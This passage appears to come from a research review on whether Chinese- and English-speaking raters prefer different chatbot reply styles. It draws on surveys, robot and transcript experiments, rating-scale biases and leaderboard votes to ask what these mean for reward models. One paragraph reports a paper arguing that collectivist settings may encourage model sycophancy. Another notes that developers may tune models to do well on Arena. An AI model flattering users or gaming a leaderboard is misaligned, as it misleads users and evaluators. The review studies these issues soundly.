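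The rater also isn't always the user. A paid annotator loses no face when reading a blunt reply about someone else's budget. They may judge by what seems proper, as participants in the quantifier study had to, and choose the gentler response even though they would want the blunt one for themselves.

A simple model separates what the language studies measured from what a reward model needs. Suppose that a reader in group $g$ values response $y$ at

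$$u_g(y) = \beta_g\,\mathrm{pol}_g(y) + \gamma_g\,\mathrm{inf}_g(y),$$

where $\mathrm{pol}_g$ is how polite the response sounds to that group, $\mathrm{inf}_g$ is how informative it seems, and $\beta_g$ and $\gamma_g$ are how much the group cares about each. Take a softened reply that loses one point of information compared with a direct one, and set $\gamma_g=1$ for everybody. Say that English-speaking readers find it one point more polite and have $\beta_g=0.5$. The softened reply is then half a point worse, and under the Bradley-Terry model 38% of them choose it.

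Suppose Chinese-speaking readers find the softened reply two points more polite. If they care half as much about politeness from a machine, with $\beta_g=0.25$, the softened reply is again half a point worse overall, and 38% choose it. If they care more, with $\beta_g=0.75$, it is half a point better, 62% choose it, and a reward model that learned from English-speaking raters misranks the pair. Ratings of tweets, Weibo posts and Wikipedia discussions can help estimate $\mathrm{pol}_g$, but not $\beta_g$.

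## Surveys of what people in China and the United States want from AI

Whether readers prefer a softened reply to a blunt one depends partly on how much they care about politeness from a machine, which is the weight $\beta_g$ in the model above. Surveys about AI come a little closer to measuring that weight than ratings of tweets do, because their questions are about machines. But participants describe an ideal system or imagine a conversation rather than choose between two replies, so these surveys provide no data for any of the four cells of the crossed design.

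### Control and connection

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports two online surveys of European American, African American and Chinese adults. The Americans answered in English and the Chinese participants in Simplified Chinese. The Chinese participants were recruited in Beijing but came from various regions.

A pilot survey tested the theory of independent and interdependent selves before it was applied to AI. Participants (131 European American, 121 African American and 121 Chinese) saw seven pictures of a person and an environment joined by two arrows of varying size, and picked the one closest to their ideal. A score of 1 meant the environment strongly influences the person, and 7 meant the reverse. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. The order fits the theory, but cultural group explained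 only 7% of the variance in answers.

In the main survey, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese participants each read about one of six imagined future systems, such as a home manager, a tutor or a monitor of endangered species. They rated how important it is for people to control what the system does, and how important it is to feel connected with it. Then they made nine choices between opposite descriptions of an ideal AI, for example one with feelings and one without. Ge and colleagues call the livelier option in each pair a "capacity to influence". Because they scored that option 2 and the other 1, subtracting 1 from an item's average gives the share of people who chose the livelier AI.

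| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Chose an AI that has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Chose an AI that has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Chose an AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Chose an AI that behaves differently across situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
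| Chose an AI that interacts on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Cultural group explained 5% of the variance in ratings of control, 17% for connection and 33% for the nine choices combined. European Americans and Chinese participants differed by about 0.5 standard deviations on control, 1.15 on connection and 1.6 on the nine choices. If ratings follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the Chinese participant would value connection more 79% of the time, and the European American would rate control higher 65% of the time.

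Chinese participants wanted both control over AI and connection with it, and rated the two about equally important. European Americans rated control 1.6 points higher than connection.

The answers about control also complicate the prediction that Chinese readers will like more deference. In this survey, European Americans wanted AI to be a subordinate, while about half of the Chinese participants would let it set the terms. But being subordinate is different from sounding deferential, since a hotel clerk can be very courteous while refusing a late checkout. The survey asked about who should be in charge, so it is only weak evidence about which wording people prefer.

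General enthusiasm about AI might be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. All nine of the livelier options describe an AI that does more or is more present in people's lives, so an enthusiast might pick most of them. Liu and colleagues cite global surveys in which people in China view AI more favourably than people in Western countries do, and they attribute some of this to government policy and supportive media coverage. The nine choices were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86), but they would be under either explanation.

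The Chinese participants were also younger than the European Americans (32 on average, against 40), more often men (70% against 46%) and higher on their country's income ladder. Controlling for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI barely changed the results. For instance, the gap in connection went from 1.20 points to 1.25. About a third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with a tenth of the European Americans, but Ge and colleagues got the same results with everyone included.

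### Two groups of English speakers

African American participants' ratings of control did not differ significantly from those of European Americans. Their average for connection was 43% of the way from the European American average to the Chinese one, and their average for the nine choices combined was 27% of the way.

African Americans and European Americans differed by half a point on connection. Neither nationality nor translation can explain that gap, because both groups live in the same country and answered the same questions in the same language. Translation could explain part of the gap between Americans and Chinese participants, since "a sense of connection" may sound more or less intimate in Chinese.

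For a reward model, this means that the taste of "English-speaking raters" depends on which English speakers a developer hires.

### Expecting to enjoy a chatbot

Ge and colleagues defined AI broadly, and their scenarios did not cover chatbots specifically. Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine asked about chatbots directly in "Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots" (*Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*). A press account, *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025), describes two studies with a total of 1,659 participants, who reported how much they expected to enjoy a hypothetical conversation with a chatbot and how they would feel if someone else formed a social connection with one.

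The first study surveyed 675 university students in Canada. Students of East Asian heritage were less uncomfortable than students of European heritage with other people bonding with a chatbot. Among the East Asian students, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking with the chatbot more than those born there did. Ancestry alone can't explain that difference. Where people grow up also seems to matter, and a dataset that records only raters' ethnicity would not capture this.

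This is also the closest these surveys come to separating the effect of the rater from the effect of the language. All the students attended university in Canada and probably answered in English, in which case the differences among them come from the people rather than the language of the survey. However, the label "East Asian" covers more than Chinese students.

The second study covered 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese and Japanese adults were more positive than Americans about conversations between people and chatbots. Chinese participants also scored highest on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human, followed by Japanese and then American participants. Folk and colleagues suggest that religions with animist roots make people more inclined to humanize machines. Exposure to advanced technology, which they also measured,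 didn't fully explain the differences. Setionago reports the direction of all these results but not their size.

*How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* reports a similar result from a separate experiment. Chinese participants scored higher than Americans on anthropomorphism and found a service robot warmer, but the two groups didn't differ on how competent they found it.

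Anthropomorphism matters here because only people have face. Someone who regards a chatbot as a kind of person may take "your figures are wrong" as a slight, while someone who regards it as a calculator just reads the words as output. On that reasoning, Chinese readers would care more about politeness from a chatbot. But if the chatbot seems like a close friend, the rule about intimates implies the opposite. The surveys measured how human the chatbot seemed, but not what kind of person it seemed to be.

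### What people post about assistants

An advantage of studying social media posts is that nobody has to imagine a hypothetical situation. Liu and colleagues analysed 753,807 tweets from the United States and 199,089 Weibo posts, written between July 2017 and January 2023. They used a topic model to sort the posts, then grouped the topics by hand.

| Share of sorted posts | United States (Twitter) | China (Weibo) |
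|---|---|---|
| Tasks, such as setting an alarm | 44.2% | 10.9% |
| Social exchanges, such as joking or flirting | 3.7% | 16.8% |
| Opinions and experiences | 17.3% | 34.3% |

These differences agree with the survey results on connection. However, the percentages leave out posts that the model couldn't assign to any topic, which make up 52% of the tweets and 62% of the Weibo posts. Posts also don't show how often people use Siri for each task, because people seldom post about the alarm they set every morning and are more likely to share a flirtatious answer than a correct weather forecast.

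The results on warmth depend on how the agents are grouped. Liu and colleagues measured how closely the names of assistants were associated with words for warm or cold, on a scale from −2 to +2. Across all agents, the United States scored 0.895 and China 0.223, but when the agents were split by type, China scored higher in five of six categories. The researchers suggest that Americans see the agents as warm but also threatening. That could explain why American posts were warmer but less positive overall, but not why the order on warmth reverses in most categories. Twitter and Weibo also required separate language models, so their scores may not be directly comparable.

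The data also mix differences between products with differences between countries. The only virtual companion in the American data is Replika and the only one in the Chinese data is Xiaoice, so comparing attitudes to companions means comparing two apps. Political topics made up 2.2% of the sorted tweets and none of the Weibo posts, and Liu and colleagues warn that censorship and self-censorship may shape what people write on Weibo. ChatGPT came out two months before the data end, so most of the posts are about Siri, Alexa and their Chinese counterparts, which mostly gave short answers and were rarely used for tasks such as critiquing a business plan.

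### How rating scales create or hide a difference

Psychologists have long worried that people in different countries use rating scales differently. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, examined answers to 57 seven-point questions from high-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The 1,357 Taipei students chose the midpoint on 26% of questions, and the 2,174 American students on 21%. The Americans chose 1 or 7 more often, on 26% of questions compared with 22% for the Taipei students.

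To see whether these habits distorted comparisons, Chen and colleagues merged the seven points into three, so that a strong "yes" and a mild one counted the same, and then also dropped the midpoint answers. Taipei and American students differed significantly on 47 questions at first, 46 after the merging and 44 after the midpoints were dropped. For Canadian and American students, whose original answers were closer, the number fell from 27 to 16. So habits of this size matter mainly when the real difference is small. Answers about school from Taipei teenagers thirty years ago are an imperfect guide to mainland adults today, but the same method can be used on any survey.

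Applied to the ratings that Ge and colleagues collected, a Chinese preference for the midpoint would pull Chinese averages toward 3. It can't explain the result on connection, because European Americans averaged below 3 and Chinese participants above it, and a pull toward the middle doesn't carry an average past the middle. It could in principle explain the result on control, where both averages are above 3. Chinese answers would have to be squeezed 40% closer to the midpoint, though, and that should also have shrunk their spread by 40%. The standard deviations were in fact nearly equal, at 0.91 for Chinese participants and 0.93 for European Americans. (The check is rough, because the American answers crowd against the top of the scale.)

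The reference-group effect is harder to detect. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) points out that people judge themselves against others around them. Someone in Chengdu who rates the statement "I care about my family's wishes" may mean "about as much as other people here". If everyone does this, each country's average ends up near the middle of the scale and a real difference between countries disappears.

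Heine and colleagues found that experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires did not show this difference. When the researchers manipulated which group participants compared themselves with, the expected differences grew. People from different cultural backgrounds within one country also differed more than people from different countries, presumably because they compared themselves with the same people. This lends some support to the Canadian student study, which Heine also co-wrote. It is still unclear how strong this reference group effect is in general. *What’s wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, a preprint that tests the effect on two large international surveys, describes it as widely discussed but under-examined.

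Here is an invented example of each problem. Take the statement "An assistant should soften criticism", rated from 1 to 7.

Suppose that 70% of people in both countries agree with a statement and 30% disagree. Americans mark 6 for agreement and 2 for disagreement, while Chinese respondents mark 5 and 3. The American average is $0.7\times6+0.3\times2=4.8$ and the Chinese average is $0.7\times5+0.3\times3=4.4$. The averages differ by 0.4 even though opinion is the same in both countries.

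Suppose Chinese and American respondents really do differ in how much they want replies softened. On an outside observer's scale from 0 to 10, applied to both countries, Chinese respondents average 6 and Americans 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. On the questionnaire, each respondent uses 4 to mean "about as much as people here" and answers higher or lower from there. Both countries average 4.0 on the questionnaire, which hides the difference. Respondents then see two replies, and those above 5 on the observer's scale pick the softened one.

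| | Chinese average rating | American average rating | Chinese who pick the softened reply | Americans who pick it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wish, different use of the scale | 4.4 | 4.8 | 70% | 70% |
| Different wish, different comparison group | 4.0 | 4.0 | 75% | 25% |

A forced choice between two replies removes the first problem because it has no midpoint or extremes. It also removes most of the second, as long as the options are actual replies, because people then compare the replies with each other rather than comparing themselves with their neighbours. The second problem returns when raters score single texts for politeness, as they did with the tweets and Weibo posts, because "polite" may then mean polite by local standards.

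The nine questions in the survey by Ge and colleagues were also forced choices, and they produced its largest gap, so differences in how people use rating scales are unlikely to explain it. But the options were abstract descriptions. People still had to decide how much autonomy counts as "little", and they may well have done so by comparing it with what they see around them.

### From a wish to a choice between replies

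A wish for connection could lead someone to prefer either of the two replies about the café. The softened reply thanks the user and mentions the family, which might feel like connection, while the direct one says what a close friend might say. A wish for control could also favor either reply. A user who wants control might resent being told "No", or might prefer that reply because it gives the facts plainly and ends by leaving the decision to them. Of the four dimensions of style, only politeness has a fairly natural link to what these surveys measured. None of the surveys included a question about whether a reply should criticize openly, or whether "your family would share the risk" is a good reason.

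Even where the link is natural, it may be weak. Ge and colleagues say they don't know whether people's stated preferences predict how they interact with an actual AI. Suppose that, within each country, the wish for connection has a correlation of 0.2 with liking for warmly worded replies, and that the countries differ in no other relevant way. The gap of 1.15 standard deviations in the wish for connection would then produce a gap of $0.2\times1.15=0.23$ standard deviations in liking for warm replies. If 40% of American raters chose the warmer reply in some pair, 49% of Chinese raters would choose it, and a reward model trained on American labels would still rank the pair correctly for both groups. With a correlation of 0.5, 63% of Chinese raters would choose the warmer reply, and the same reward model would misrank the pair for them.

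## Experiments with Chinese and Western participants

An experiment can measure how people react to what a machine says instead of asking them what they want. Researchers change one feature of what the machine says, show the versions to people from two countries, and compare their reactions. Few experiments have done this with Chinese and Western participants. Those that come closest to testing directness used robots and are more than fifteen years old.

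### Robots that hint

In *Effects of communication style and culture on ability to accept recommendations from robots*, Rau, Li and Li (2009) gave Chinese and German participants advice from a robot that spoke either explicitly or implicitly. To invent an example, an explicit robot might say "Take the second route" and an implicit one "The second route is usually quieter at this hour". Chinese participants were more inclined than Germans to accept the robot's advice. This difference seems to have come mainly from the implicit robot, since the groups didn't differ significantly when the robot was explicit.

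This doesn't show that Chinese participants preferred hints, because they may have followed both robots equally while Germans ignored the one that hinted. In that case, a reward model trained on German raters would rank explicit advice first without contradicting a majority of Chinese raters. Germans are also an imperfect substitute for English speakers. Hall considered German communication even lower in context than American, so the gap between Chinese and American participants could be smaller.

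Wang, Rau and colleagues (2010), in *When in Rome*, ran a similar test with Chinese and American participants. Each participant worked with a robot and could change a decision after hearing its recommendation. Switching from explicit to implicit speech did more for the robot's influence on Chinese participants than for its influence on Americans. Statisticians call this an interaction. If $m$ is the share of decisions that people change to follow the robot, the interaction is

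$$I=(m_{\text{Chinese, implicit}}-m_{\text{Chinese, explicit}})-(m_{\text{US, implicit}}-m_{\text{US, explicit}}).$$

A positive value can arise even when both groups respond better to the same style. The percentages here are invented.

| | Chinese, implicit | Chinese, explicit | US, implicit | US, explicit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups favour opposite styles | 40% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
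| Both groups favour the explicit style | 30% | 35% | 35% | 60% | 20 points |

If choices between replies followed the same pattern, a reward model trained on American labels would misrank replies for Chinese raters only where the two groups favour opposite styles. The robot experiments give some evidence that they do. Wang and colleagues describe their result as people heeding robots that behave in ways normal for those people's culture. In an earlier experiment with only Chinese participants, *Responsiveness to robots* (Wang, Robinson and colleagues) found that participants responded more to an implicit robot than to an explicit one.

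In the Chinese-only experiment, the robot's hints worked better even though the robot was new to the participants. This also counts against the idea that people used to decoding hints want a machine to be explicit because they share no history with it. There was some evidence that participants responded more when they thought of the robot as a member of their own group, which fits the theory of interdependent selves.

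Rau co-wrote all three studies, so they are not independent. Their results on general attitudes are also inconsistent. Chinese participants were more accepting of the robot's advice than Germans were, but in the comparison with Americans they were more negative about robots and relied less on the advice. The effect of style was in the same direction in both comparisons.

People can also follow curt advice they resent, whereas a rater comparing two replies can pick the more pleasant one. A robot in the room also differs from text on a screen. Liu and colleagues cite a review of 33 experiments in which people perceived physically present robots more positively than virtual characters.

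Li, Rau and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of communication styles on acceptance of recommendations in intercultural collaboration*, studied explicit and implicit recommendations between people in Chinese-American, Chinese-German and Chinese-Korean teams. To test whether people apply the same standards to human advisers and chatbots, an experiment could give the same advice through both and measure how much of the Chinese response to implicit recommendations carries over to chatbots.

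### Chatbot transcripts about mental health

*AI chatbots in mental health* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and more recent experiment, in which 394 participants in the United States and 401 in China read transcripts of a person talking to ChatGPT about anxiety or depression. The person's opening messages came from real posts on Reddit and a Chinese support forum.

They varied whether ChatGPT's replies included emojis, whether the person shared painful feelings or asked practical questions, and whether the conversation was a single exchange or a longer one in which the person asked follow-up questions and ChatGPT built on its earlier answers. Participants read their assigned transcript, then rated the quality of the information, the emotional support ChatGPT seemed to offer, and how likely they would be to use such a system.

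*Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* (Petrova, 2026) is a press account of the results. Americans rated the information lower when the replies contained emojis. When the person in the transcript was sharing painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use the service. Longer conversations raised American ratings on every measure. Chinese ratings didn't change with any of the three features, and they were the most favourable overall.

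The Chinese participants' general enthusiasm fits the surveys, but their lack of response to emojis is more surprising, since people who want to feel connected to an AI might be expected to like a chatbot that uses them. Lee and colleagues suggest that Chinese users may judge the whole context of an interaction rather than small details of style, and that the wide use of automated services in China may make people there more trusting to begin with.

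The experiment is only indirect evidence about the four dimensions of style. An emoji may add warmth, but it doesn't make a criticism more or less open or place the user above the speaker. Conversation length isn't a feature of any single reply, so it can't distinguish the two responses in an ordinary preference pair.

### What unchanged ratings can mean

Petrova gives no effect sizes and mentions no test of the interaction, which would show whether the effect of emojis differs between the countries. Such a test is needed because an effect can be significant in one country and not in the other without the two effects differing significantly. Suppose that emojis lower ratings by 0.25 standard deviations in the United States and by 0.10 in China, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the American effect is significant, but the difference between the effects is 0.15, with a standard error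 of 0.14, so it could easily be chance.

The sample was large enough to reliably detect moderate effects but not small ones. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 200 people in each country saw emojis and 200 didn't. With groups of that size, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations would be detected four times out of five, but a difference of 0.2 only about half the time. The American finding about emojis and painful feelings comes from half as many people, so a matching Chinese effect would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations to be detected four times out of five.

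Many answers from Chinese participants were also at the top of the scale, which left little room for a feature to raise them further. This can also make a drop harder to detect, depending on how many people were affected. Suppose emojis lower everyone's real opinion by a third of a standard deviation. In a group whose ratings are well below the top, the experiment would detect this about 90% of the time. If half of the people who read plain text would have rated it above the top of the scale if they could, the visible drop shrinks by about 40%, but the ratings also vary less, so the chance of detection falls only to about 84%. If 80% would have done so, it falls to about 64%.

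A crowded scale could therefore easily have hidden one moderate effect in China. It less convincingly explains why none of the three features made a difference, unless their effects were small.

Translation may have weakened the manipulation. ChatGPT wrote longer replies in Chinese than in English, so the researchers had it translate the English replies into Chinese, and three bilingual native speakers of Mandarin checked the results. This kept the content comparable, but translation can flatten tone. Translation doesn't change emojis, but readers may still interpret them differently. Younger Chinese users are often said to read the plain smiley as cold or sarcastic. If some participants found an emoji friendly and others found it sarcastic, their reactions could cancel out in the average.

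The rating method also matters. A reader may hardly notice the emojis in a single transcript but will notice them at once when shown the same reply with and without them. Raters who label preference pairs also compare two replies side by side. Chinese participants who gave both versions the same rating might still choose clearly between them if they saw them together.

If Chinese raters are indifferent to the emojis, a reward model that follows American taste doesn't misrank responses for them. It would misrank only if most of them preferred the emojis, and these results give no evidence that they do.

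### Experiments on the style of chat-model replies

No experiment published in English appears to have had Chinese-speaking and English-speaking participants judge the same chat-model replies while researchers varied directness, deference, collectivist framing or politeness. Such an experiment would be less demanding than the full crossed design, since each group could read the replies in its own language. Chinese-language journals may contain one.

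Some recent studies make similar comparisons but lack either Chinese or Western participants. *PragAlign* (2026) had Chinese and Japanese participants rank three drafts from a reply assistant, each produced by a different method. One method's name, Direct, may refer to how it produced the draft rather than to the draft's tone.

| Drafting method | Chinese: ranked first | Chinese: ranked last | Japanese: ranked first | Japanese: ranked last |
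|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.6% | 46.7% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Rule | 33.3% | 41.1% | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| PragAlign | 51.1% | 12.2% | 40.0% | 36.7% |

Chinese participants ranked the PragAlign draft above the Direct one 77.8% of the time. Their comments praised clarity and politeness, and their criticisms were more often that a draft was too direct or too detailed. The Japanese rankings didn't differ significantly between methods, but the Japanese percentages are all consistent with just 30 rankings, so the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Even so, Chinese participants ranked the Direct draft last more often than any other draft, while Japanese participants ranked it last less often than any other.

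The Chinese participants' complaints about directness seem to support Hall, but without an English-speaking group we can't tell whether English speakers would complain as much. *Polite But Boring* (2026) compared direct and polite feedback from a chatbot, but did not compare cultures. Participants called the direct chatbot "forceful", "blunt" and "rude", and several wanted to resist or rebel against it. Reactions to the polite chatbot were mostly positive or neutral. If all of these participants had been Chinese, the same comments would have looked like evidence about Chinese culture.

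Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked 36 participants to evaluate AI replies written for Chinese American family caregivers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 produced the replies with and without cultural prompting, which is an instruction to take the user's culture into account. Such a study can show whether the instruction improves replies for these caregivers, but it would need a second group of raters reading the same replies to show that the caregivers' preferences differ from other people's.

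*Lessons Without Borders?*, the study of story morals, tests people's choices across cultures. Its survey varied whether a moral was written for the story shown or for another one, and whether it came from the reader's own culture or a different one. It found that culture influenced the choices, but less than whether the moral fitted the story. In every condition, participants preferred morals written by language models to those written by people. But a moral is a conclusion about a story, so these results provide little evidence about the wording of advice.

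Other studies have varied style without asking people what they prefer. *Should We Respect LLMs* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the politeness of prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese and measured how well models performed tasks. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared model advice on 600 questions across 12 languages. Language models scored the advice for features such as tentativeness and positive tone, and the effects of different prompting strategies varied substantially between models. An experiment that let a model write freely in each language would therefore compare different texts as well as different readers, and its results might not hold for another model.

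### Coverage of the four dimensions

Researchers have a prediction about deference but have not tested it in an experiment with both groups. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper on sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user), suggests that collectivist settings may encourage sycophancy as a sign of loyalty, while people in individualist settings are more sensitive to whether praise is authentic. Sycophancy overlaps only partly with deference, since a model can agree with a bad plan in a familiar tone or tell users very respectfully that they are wrong.

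An easy way to test collectivist framing would be to compare two replies that give the same advice equally directly but for different reasons, one because "your family would share the risk" and the other because "you would carry the risk". In the closest experiment, Chinese participants responded more to a robot they thought of as part of their own group, but this changed who was speaking rather than the reasons given.

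| Dimension | Chinese and Western participants, any machine | Chinese-speaking and English-speaking participants, chat-model replies | Closest other experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | Robots giving implicit or explicit advice | None found | Chinese and Japanese rankings of reply drafts, with comments on directness |
| Deference | None found | None found | None found |
| Collectivist framing | None found | None found | Robot presented as in-group or out-group, Chinese participants only |
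| Politeness | None found | None found | Chinese and Japanese rankings of reply drafts, with comments on politeness |

*Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment on chatbots' communication style, found that a friendly style can improve how people perceive the communication. It called for evaluations of style across cultures and recommended basing a chatbot's style on what each user prefers instead of inferring it from demographics. That would help a Chinese user who wants a blunt answer, whatever Chinese users prefer on average, but only if the user knows about the setting and changes it.

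## Votes on public model-comparison sites

On a model-comparison site, anyone can type a question, read two models' replies side by side and vote for the better one. The voters are people who wanted an answer, and some sites have collected votes in both Chinese and English. But the sites use the votes to rank models, and a model can win for many reasons besides its tone.

### How votes become a ranking

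Arena, the best-known of these sites, was formerly called LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena. It hides the names of the two models until the visitor has voted. Visitors can choose either reply, call a tie or mark both as bad. The site then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. A reward model scores each reply separately, but a leaderboard gives each model a single score that averages over everything people asked it. Leaderboards usually report these scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model that leads another by $\Delta$ points should win a share of

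$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

of their decisive votes. A lead of 50 points means 57% of votes, 100 points means 64% and 400 points means 91%.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar system built into a chat application. The application occasionally interrupts a conversation to show a second model's reply next to the current model's. Scale estimates the margin of error by refitting the ranking many times on resampled votes. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it by more than the margin of error, so several models can share first place.

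Margins of error can be very wide on a leaderboard for a single language. On 21 December 2025, the French board on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 52,096 votes for 178 models, or about 585 comparisons per model, since each vote compares two models. A Baidu model ranked first with 179 votes and a margin of error of 47 points either way, so its true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 38. A leaderboard for Chinese prompts needs far more votes per model than that before its ranking is reliable.

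### Style control

Voters reward length and formatting as well as content. On Showdown, a reply 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Style control tries to separate this effect from the quality of the model by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(\theta_a-\theta_b+\gamma\cdot\varphi\big)$$

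Here $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the strengths of the two models, $\varphi$ lists measurable differences between their replies, and $\gamma$ is how much voters reward each difference. The regression estimates the strengths and $\gamma$ together, so it can attribute some of a wordy model's wins to its wordiness.

Arena controls for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Scale controls for length, formatting and loading time. When Scale controlled only for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth. When it controlled only for formatting, OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth.

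Leaderboards use style control to remove voters' taste from the ranking. To study taste itself, the style coefficients $\gamma$ are more useful than the ranking. If Chinese and English votes produced different values of $\gamma$ for the same feature, that would be evidence that the two groups have different preferences. However, Arena and Scale don't control for directness, deference, collectivist framing or politeness.

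### A comparison site for Chinese users

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) launched a Chinese counterpart to Arena in late September 2024. Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025, *FlagEval-Arena*) promoted the site on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to reach people outside the technical community. They also gave newcomers ready-made prompts. The site had collected tens of thousands of valid votes when they wrote the paper, most through its Chinese interface.

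Zheng and colleagues classified a sample of about 2,000 text prompts from visitors by hand: 68% were information seeking, 13% were writing and 8% were related to programming. Only 0.72% concerned the user's own emotions or assumptions, where the choice between blunt and gentle replies would probably matter most.

A large difference in taste could therefore have almost no effect on the ranking. Suppose one model is always direct and another always gentle, and Chinese voters choose the direct reply 40% of the time on these personal prompts, while English voters choose it 70% of the time. If the two groups vote identically on everything else, the 30-point gap changes the overall win rate by $0.0072\times30\approx0.2$ percentage points, or about 1.5 Elo points, which is far less than the margin of error.

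Visitors to FlagEval-Arena also called fewer ties than Arena's visitors did.

| Vote | LM Arena sample | FlagEval-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| One reply is better | 64.1% | 85.1% |
| Tie | 18.8% | 8.6% |
| Both are bad | 17.2% | 6.3% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute FlagEval-Arena's lower rate of ties to its interface, which lets people say that a reply is either "better" or "much better", so someone with a slight preference has an option that fits. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese voters are more decisive. In the comparison of rating scales described earlier, Taipei students chose the midpoint more often than American students, which would if anything predict more ties in Chinese. The Arena sample also dates from 2023, when models were weaker, which may explain some of the votes for "both bad". But a more recent set of Arena votes still has about twice the rate of ties (18%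 against 9%, leaving out votes for "both bad"), so the age of the sample doesn't explain the whole difference.

The extra options also let voters show how strongly they prefer a response, which ordinary preference labels don't. Zheng and colleagues count "A is much better" as a full win for A and "A is better" as three quarters of a win, so if every voter mildly preferred A, the fitted scores would be the same as if 75% strongly preferred A and 25% strongly preferred B. Ignoring the strength of the votes made no notable difference to the ranking.

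When the team applied style control, the models' scores moved closer together and some models with long or heavily formatted replies dropped from the top. This suggests Chinese voters reward length and formatting, as Showdown's users do. But Zheng and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal, because models on their site that formatted their replies well also tended to give more comprehensive or caring answers. $\gamma$ may therefore partly measure content.

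Voters on the two sites also appear to respond differently to speed. Visitors to FlagEval-Arena strongly preferred quick models to early reasoning models, which generate reasoning before they answer. On Showdown, replies that took longer to load tended to win more votes. Scale suggests that users associate a long wait with a thorough answer, although an unmeasured factor could also explain the correlation. Neither team has compared waits of the same length, which would be necessary before concluding that Chinese users are less patient.

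### Claude 3.5 in Chinese

The clearest difference between the English and Chinese rankings on FlagEval-Arena in March 2025 was that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models were among the strongest in English but missing from the top group in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues note that Arena's Chinese category showed the same pattern.

Scale AI's Chinese-language leaderboard, which the company stopped updating in March 2025, used annotators instead of public votes. Experts fluent in Chinese wrote 1,000 original prompts. Annotators compared two models' replies on a seven-point scale, and Scale had each task done three times. OpenAI's o1 came first with 1,165 points. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 18th of the 21 models listed, with 930 points. On the standard Elo scale, it would have won 36% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which had 1,029 points.

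Claude 3.5 probably did have a weakness in Chinese, since three sources with different raters agree. The rankings don't show what it was. Scale's annotators also checked each reply against a list of criteria, including whether it was factually accurate, followed instructions, had a suitable tone and avoided awkward sentence structures carried over from languages like English. A model could lose votes for failing any of these. If Scale published the results for each criterion, readers could check whether the replies had the wrong tone or were written in poor Chinese.

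The developer's nationality doesn't explain the order well. Two of the bottom four models on Scale's list, Qwen 2 72B and Yi 1.5 34B, came from Chinese companies, although both were fairly small.

These results are now out of date. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* of 17 October 2025 ranked the newer of the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions 56th overall. Two later Claude models shared first place with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek ranked 3rd, 9th and 11th. If Chinese developers tune their models on Chinese raters' choices, this doesn't seem to have lost the models many votes among Arena's international visitors. That is weak evidence that Chinese and international raters have similar tastes, because the developers may also have tuned their models to do well on Arena.

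### Are voters more consistent within a language?

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim about language in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. They analysed 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. A single ranking fitted to all the votes predicted individual choices poorly, giving the winning model at least a 70% chance of winning in only about a tenth of the votes. When they fitted separate rankings by language or language family, the scores spread out far more and the rankings predicted votes with much more confidence. They conclude that the apparent noise in the global ranking comes from mixing groups that are internally consistent but disagree with each other.

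If this is right and holds for Chinese and English, a leaderboard that pools the two languages hides a real disagreement about models. But several features of the analysis make votes within each language look more consistent than they are.

The main problem is overfitting. Moondra and colleagues fit a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes, then measure how well it predicts those same votes. If 50 votes cover all 52 models, each model appears in fewer than two comparisons on average. The Bradley-Terry model can then fit almost all the votes by placing each winner far above the loser, except where votes form a loop, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If 50 voters compared random pairs of models and decided by tossing a coin, on average at most about seven of their votes would be part of a loop. The fitted ranking could "predict" the other 43 or so with near certainty, although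 the voters had no preferences.

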